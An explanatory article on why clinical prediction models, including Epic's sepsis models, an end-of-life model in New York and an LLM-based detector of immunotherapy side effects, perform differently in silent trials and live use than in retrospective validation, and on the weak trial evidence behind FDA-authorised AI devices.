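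Validation described as "prospective" can also use retrospective data. Vaid, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning to Predict Mortality and Critical Events*, trained a model on 1,514 COVID-19 patients at one New York hospital. Its AUROC for predicting death within seven days was 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.86 at four other hospitals. It did similarly well in what they call prospective validation, on 383 patients admitted in the three weeks after 1 May 2020. But the researchers collected those records retrospectively, so this was a short temporal split.

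### An end-of-life model in New York

Major and Aphinyanaphongs (2020) tested one model on old records and then in live use at three hospitals. At admission, the model estimates whether an adult will die or enter hospice care within 60 days, so that doctors can offer supportive care sooner. Its inputs cover the year up to the day before admission, so no data from the current stay can leak in.

The researchers trained the model on admissions from 2015 and 2016 and tested it on those from 2017, excluding patients who were also in the training data. They then chose a threshold at which three out of four flags on the test data would be correct. After a 12-week silent trial, the model ran live for nine months.

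| | Test on 2017 admissions | Live, October 2018 to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 46,458 | 41,728 |
| AUROC | 0.872 | not measured |
| Share of admissions flagged | about 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 65% (50 of 77) |

The drop from 75% to 65% could be due to chance. With only 77 flags, the 95% confidence interval for the live figure runs from roughly 54% to 75%. Some drop was also likely because the researchers had chosen the threshold on the same test data that gave the 75%. Of the 27 patients whose flags were counted as wrong, 17 died or entered hospice care after the 60 days, so most of those flags were early.

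The live figure leaves out 27 other flags that the researchers judged ill-timed. Eleven were for patients admitted for hospice care, five for patients who had just had a transplant, and 11 for visits that the hospital's system had wrongly labelled as inpatient stays. The 2017 test could not have shown the hospice problem because the researchers had removed hospice admissions from its data. If staff had received all 104 flags, only 48% would have been both well timed and correct.

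The live AUROC and sensitivity are unknown because the researchers collected outcomes only for flagged patients. In the 2017 test, the threshold flagged only 4.6% of the patients who died or entered hospice care.

The test also differed from live use because it excluded returning patients, whom the live model had to score. The published counts imply that this removed about 10,000 admissions, 18% of the 2017 total. About 7.6% of the excluded admissions ended in death or hospice care within 60 days, compared with 3.6% of those kept in the test. Other things being equal, the returning patients' higher risk should have raised the live predictive value, so it does not explain the fall.

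The temporal split did show, before the model went live, that it performed worse at a Brooklyn hospital, with an AUROC of 0.838 there and 0.889 at the other hospitals. The Brooklyn hospital had joined the group's record system in August 2016, so it supplied 10% of the training admissions but 38% of the test admissions. In nine months of live use, the model flagged only 10 Brooklyn patients. A separate threshold for Brooklyn, set to the same 75% predictive value, would have flagged 55.

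### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis during the rest of their stay. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic took its labels from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when clinicians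 would recognize sepsis. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition close to the one that US health agencies use.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They represented each stay by the highest score the model had given up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier. They used the hospital's alert threshold.

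| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The AUROC of 0.62 therefore still includes many scores from after doctors had begun to act. An AUROC of 0.47 means that, before doctors suspected sepsis, the model could not pick out the patients who would develop it.

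Moving the cutoff to before treatment removes inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicion, such as antibiotics, and also requires the model to predict earlier, with less information. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's fall may therefore come from predicting earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what staff had already done.

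Using the highest score from each stay probably exaggerates the contrast, because that score tends to be higher in long stays. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. This difference could push the AUROC below 0.5 unless the researchers also cut off the scores of patients without sepsis early. The bias is reversed in the first row, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours.

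Epic replied that other organizations had studied the model in different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

### The second version held up better

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a single formula, and each hospital system can train it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Epic's own tests at three other sites had given AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.86.

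| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria met | AUROC before first order by clinicians | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The AUROC of the new version of Epic's sepsis model was about equal to or higher than Epic had reported, and it fell by no more than 0.03 when only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order counted. The old version, which ran silently on the same visits, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts.

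A silent trial gave a similar result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on visits from early 2023 to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They then ran it on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89, against 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's figures. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 20%, the top of Epic's range of 14% to 20%. In both studies, the comparison with Epic's figures is only approximate, because Epic's figures come from other hospitals and from versions trained on other data.

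These AUROCs are high in large part because many patients were easy to classify. In the silent trial, 68% of the visits were to an emergency department by people who then went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The Michigan studies of the first version covered only hospital inpatients, so part of the apparent improvement between versions comes from the different mix of patients. However, the four-system study also found an improvement when both versions scored the same visits.

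The AUROC also depends on whether patients or individual predictions are scored. When Wong and colleagues also scored every prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed at any time in the stay, the AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Many researchers validate sepsis models only per patient, for example by each patient's highest prediction, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

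It is less clear how well the second version warns doctors before they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that performance did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, using the definition of sepsis on which they had trained the model. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance did not decline significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. A different mix of patients may explain some of the drop, because another measure, which rises when positives are more common, went up as the AUROC fell.

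The model also gives only modest warning. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the median warning in the silent trial came 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the same kind of definition. Many of the model's warnings may therefore come after an attentive doctor would have acted. But clinicians on a busy ward may notice sepsis later than clinicians reading a case summary, so the survey probably overstates how early they would act.

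### A system that scored lower in a silent trial

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. The F1 score for current side effects fell from 0.92 on 263 old notes to 0.72 on 884 new notes in a three-month silent trial. The score for past side effects in the trial was 0.79.

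The live score pools three labels (how severe the side effect was, whether the drug caused it and how certain the doctor was), while the 0.92 covers only whether there was a side effect. But the F1 score on the old notes was at least 0.92 for each of the three labels for current events, so most of the fall is probably real.

Gallifant and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to changes in how doctors write notes and in the mix of cases. The mix alone can have a large effect. For example, a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has an F1 score of 0.92 if half of the notes describe a side effect. If only a tenth do, the same system scores 0.77, because a larger share of its flags are false.

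The researchers then randomly varied whether 17 research staff had the system's help while reviewing notes. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff were more likely to get every label right. Agreement between staff rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, accuracy in grading severity did not clearly improve, so staff may have agreed more partly because they all saw the same suggestions. The system saved time despite its lower score in the silent trial, which neither F1 score could have predicted.

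### Separating the causes of a fall

A score can fall in clinical use because leaked information is no longer available, because the patients are different, because practice has changed, or because staff act on the predictions. A hospital can estimate how much each cause contributes by changing one factor at a time. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test | AUROC | Main cause of the fall from the row above |
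|---|---|---|
| Published test on 2023 records | 0.90 | |
| Same records, with only inputs available at the index time | 0.84 | Leakage removed |
| Same records, weighted to match the 2026 patients | 0.82 | Different patients |
| Silent trial in 2026 | 0.80 | Changed practice, or faults in the live data |
| Live use in 2026 | 0.76 | Staff act on the predictions |

The weighting in the third row can correct only for recorded characteristics, such as age or type of ward. Each difference is also uncertain, so small ones may be due to chance.

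Leakage can be found without a live test. Kamran and colleagues used only stored scores and the times of clinicians' orders to show that the first Epic model failed when only scores from before treatment were counted. Splitting the data by patient or date would not have been enough to find the problem, because it was in which scores were counted and what the inputs contained.

The effect of *different patients* can be partly foreseen. The New York team's temporal split showed the weaker performance in Brooklyn because that hospital's share had already grown by the test year. But splitting one hospital's records cannot show how a model will perform at a hospital with different patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 visits at nine hospitals that looked for reasons why the first Epic model's performance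 varied so much. Wong and colleagues found that the second version did worst at two large referral hospitals, where patients were more complex and sepsis more often began after admission.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that changes in practice, such as new coding systems or equipment, can lower a model's performance over time. Testing at several past cutoff dates is a fair guide to how often a model will need checking, but it can't show how the next change will affect performance.

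No data split can show the effect of staff acting on predictions, because nobody had seen the model's output when the old records were made. A silent trial can't show it either.

### When staff act on the prediction

A model can appear to perform worse in clinical use because its warnings help staff prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. In a silent trial, the positive predictive value is 40% and the sensitivity is 80%. Once staff see the flags, they treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 cases. The positive predictive value falls to 20% and the sensitivity to 67%, although the model has not changed and 20 patients have avoided deterioration. If a hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version could wrongly rate such patients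 as low risk.

Alerts can also create the outcome they predict. The four-system study's definition of sepsis requires both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient can meet the definition and the alert counts as correct. Similarly, the New York model's outcome includes entering hospice care, so a flag that leads a doctor to suggest hospice care can bring about the outcome it predicted.

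Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their AUROCs, because staff were already seeing the second version's alerts. They suggest the effect was small because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch, and because the hospitals had used alerts from the first version before, so only the source of the alerts changed. But the older alerts may already have influenced the rate before the switch, so a stable rate does not rule the effect out. The definition also misses patients whose sepsis went untreated, whom an early warning would help most.

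The cleanest solution is to show staff the output for a randomly chosen half of the patients or wards. The other half then gives a score that no alert has altered, and comparing patient outcomes between the halves shows whether the model helps. Randomizing wards is often better, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may become more watchful with the rest. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat a model as an intervention from the start and judge it by patient outcomes, but notes that randomized trials are expensive. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also recommends randomization where feasible.

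Results from weaker study designs are easy to misread. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that points to better patient outcomes with the Epic model. It compared the periods before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. They warn that the study relied on billing codes and that alerts can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die in the first year. In the second year, staff also diagnose 50 mild cases, of whom one dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, and the odds of death fall by 35%, even though no patient's chances have improved. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

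### Evidence for authorised devices

Most AI devices on the US market have no published trial that could settle such questions. Lunde (2026) searched for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

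These numbers are probably somewhat low. Lunde searched the US trial registry and PubMed, and could have missed trials that were registered only in another country or did not name the device. Some devices also do a narrow job, such as measuring an organ on a scan, that would not justify a trial with deaths as the outcome. Even if ten times as many devices had evidence on patient outcomes, the share would still be about 2%.

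The evidence varies widely even among devices for the same task. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the strongest published evidence for devices that analyze images of the eye. LumineticsCore, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, has a randomized trial. SELENA+ and Medios AI have silent prospective studies, while OphtAI and MONA DR have only retrospective ones. The published accuracy figures a hospital might use to compare these products therefore come from very different kinds of test.
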